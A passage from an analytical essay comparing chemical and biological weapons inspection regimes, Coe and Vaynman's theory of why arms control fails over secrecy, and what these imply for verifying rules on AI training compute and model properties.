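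The two sides' assumptions give very different chances of catching a cheat. Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant sites and declares 50, and inspectors visit 10 of those in a year. If a secret programme is equally likely to be at any of the 5,000, the chance of a visit is 0.2%. If the 50 declared sites are the only good places for it, a cheat would have to accept a 20% chance of a visit or work somewhere worse. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, who thought that a commercial plant would be the ideal cover for a weapons programme and that the prospect of visits would push the programme into riskier secret sites.

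Rosenberg's main reply was that the protocol was designed to raise or remove suspicions, so that intelligence agencies would know where to look, and not to catch every cheat. The American standard for verification was much stricter, requiring a high chance of detecting a breach before it became a military threat. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never judged the protocol capable of meeting that standard, and that the aim was greater transparency.

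The defenders had good evidence on secrecy. Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations, and concluded from all of them that visits could increase confidence in compliance and still protect confidential information. The draft allowed no sampling during ordinary visits and gave the host country control over access. Rosenberg blames American demands for both provisions and for much of the weakness that Mahley then criticised. In the same 2000 testimony, Mahley had said that inspections under the chemical convention showed that confidential information could be protected, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology.

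*A Tough Call*, by Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, took a middle position, arguing that the draft would improve compliance among countries willing to comply. But if the main fear is a determined cheat, inspections that help only with willing countries may not justify much exposure.

The talks collapsed that summer, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Some observers thought the talks would have failed anyway, because several other governments were demanding changes that would have weakened the ban. Mahley complained, for instance, that one delegation wanted to delete every reference to companies' confidential information.

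### Why only the chemical inspections survived

*Distinctive traces* explain part of the difference. A chemist can test a sample for a nerve agent or its breakdown products, and a lawful factory has little reason to contain either. But a laboratory may hold a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine. Iraq's example shows that chemical production is less conspicuous than Mahley claimed, but the contrast with biology is still large.

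*Similarity between lawful and forbidden work* matters more. Both conventions ban weapons according to their purpose, and in both fields the same equipment can be used for lawful or forbidden work. But chemical inspectors can compare the quantity of a listed ingredient with the plant's lawful needs. Quantity is less informative in biology because a small sample of germs can multiply. This difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, since toxins fall under both conventions and the chemical convention covers most drug factories as makers of organic chemicals.

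*The value of the exposed secrets* is a weaker explanation than it seems. Biotechnology companies worried most about their microbial strains, because a competitor with a sample can grow its own supply. But for ordinary visits, the draft protocol ruled out the sampling that could have exposed strains. It was also less intrusive overall than the chemical convention, which the United States had accepted. According to Rosenberg, Food and Drug Administration inspections of American drug factories were already more intrusive than anything in the protocol. Biodefence secrets were probably a more serious obstacle than commercial ones, because the United States government had more of them to lose than any other participant.

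Industry's wishes helped the chemical convention, but they do not clearly explain the protocol's failure. Rosenberg writes that American drug and biotechnology associations avoided taking a position on the draft, while European companies, often parts of the same multinationals, worked with governments that supported it. She thinks American officials encouraged companies to object and then used their objections as an excuse. If she is right, the companies were largely following their governments. She wrote as a committed supporter of the protocol, but it is hard to see another reason why the same firms would find visits acceptable in Europe and dangerous in America.

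The benefit the United States expected from inspections seems to have been the deciding factor. In terms of the weighing test for searches, the protocol's safeguards made inspection less of a burden than under the chemical convention, but some of them also made inspections less likely to find anything. American officials put the chance of finding anything close to zero, so even a modest risk to secrets outweighed the expected benefit. Limiting access to protect secrets can therefore reduce support for an inspection regime as well as increase it.

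### Coe and Vaynman's explanation

Political scientists have argued that this problem affects arms control generally. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rival countries that spend huge sums on weapons rarely agree to spend less, even though both would be better off. A country could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect whatever it liked, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that countries refuse because inspectors learn too much else. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

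A deal must therefore satisfy two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Leaving out a discount for future gains, their condition for deterring secret cheating is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance, which the country loses if the inspectors detect its programme or the programme succeeds and becomes known. G is the advantage of having the new weapon, compared with the country's position after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme.

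Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is 5, so τ must be at least 44%. If the country can safely admit only enough inspectors for a 30% chance of detection, no deal is possible. If it could safely allow 60%, any level between 44% and 60% would work. With no secrets at risk, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the country could admit more inspectors.

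According to Coe and Vaynman, the two requirements conflict most when the forbidden activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. They compare two bans on nuclear weapons work. Inspectors can visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing the weapons material, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases and look for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

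Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, and that the remaining doubts about his weapons contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections only when they thought the risk to other secrets was fairly small.

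These cases are important because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But the evidence from them relies heavily on what leaders believed and told one another about inspections. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons may use secrecy as an excuse, as Rosenberg accused the United States of doing.

The main rival explanation is that governments often do not want an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that it is hard to monitor without helping spies, but thinks analysts should first ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn it. Other scholars blame domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman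 answer that good enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary, so even hostile countries could reach a deal. They also argue that domestic hawks object mainly because neither side will accept such monitoring.

The biological protocol only partly fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. Mahley complained about exposed secrets, but he also claimed that no amount of inspection would work. Coe and Vaynman assume the opposite, that inspectors who could go anywhere at any time without notice would certainly detect cheating. If Mahley was right about biology, even perfect protection of secrets would not have saved the protocol.

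### Training rules that resemble each treaty

Rules on the size of training runs look more like the chemical case. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that compute suits verification because it is physical, countable and concentrated in few hands, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced chips. Those chips play a role similar to that of the listed ingredients of chemical weapons. An authority that found 50,000 of them in an undeclared building would have grounds for suspicion before it knew what they were computing.

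Rules about a model's abilities or how it was trained look more like the biological case. The UN board warns that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and current methods cannot reliably prove to outsiders what happens inside a model. The same chips and much of the same code can serve a lawful project or a forbidden one, just as a fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector with complete access could still be unsure whether the rules were being followed, which was Mahley's objection to the protocol.

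A size rule may become harder to enforce as training spreads out. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. But they expect a government trying to break a ban on large runs to divide the work among many sites, and they think inspectors might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that smaller users are not monitored. If inspectors had to watch smaller clusters, their task would become more like covering Mahley's long and changing list of laboratories.

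Managed access would also need stricter timing for AI. A factory cannot easily remove every trace of a nerve agent in 108 hours, but a developer could delete its training logs in minutes. Inspectors could allow a 108-hour delay only if an outsider already held copies of the logs. Model weights are as easy to steal and reuse as a microbial strain, so the biological draft's ban on sampling is a sensible precedent for keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

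Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns rivals that might attack each other, so it applies only loosely to a regulator and a company in the same country. California does not gain a military advantage by learning where a developer keeps its chips. The problem would be much worse if the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 led to limits on training, because each government would be opening its data centres to its main competitor. Monitoring hardware that both could trust might help, but the UN board reports no consensus on whether it is feasible, with expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Without such hardware, the two governments would find it easiest to agree on limits that each can check from outside, as the naval powers did with warships. They could, for instance, limit the number of large data centres, which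 satellites can count.
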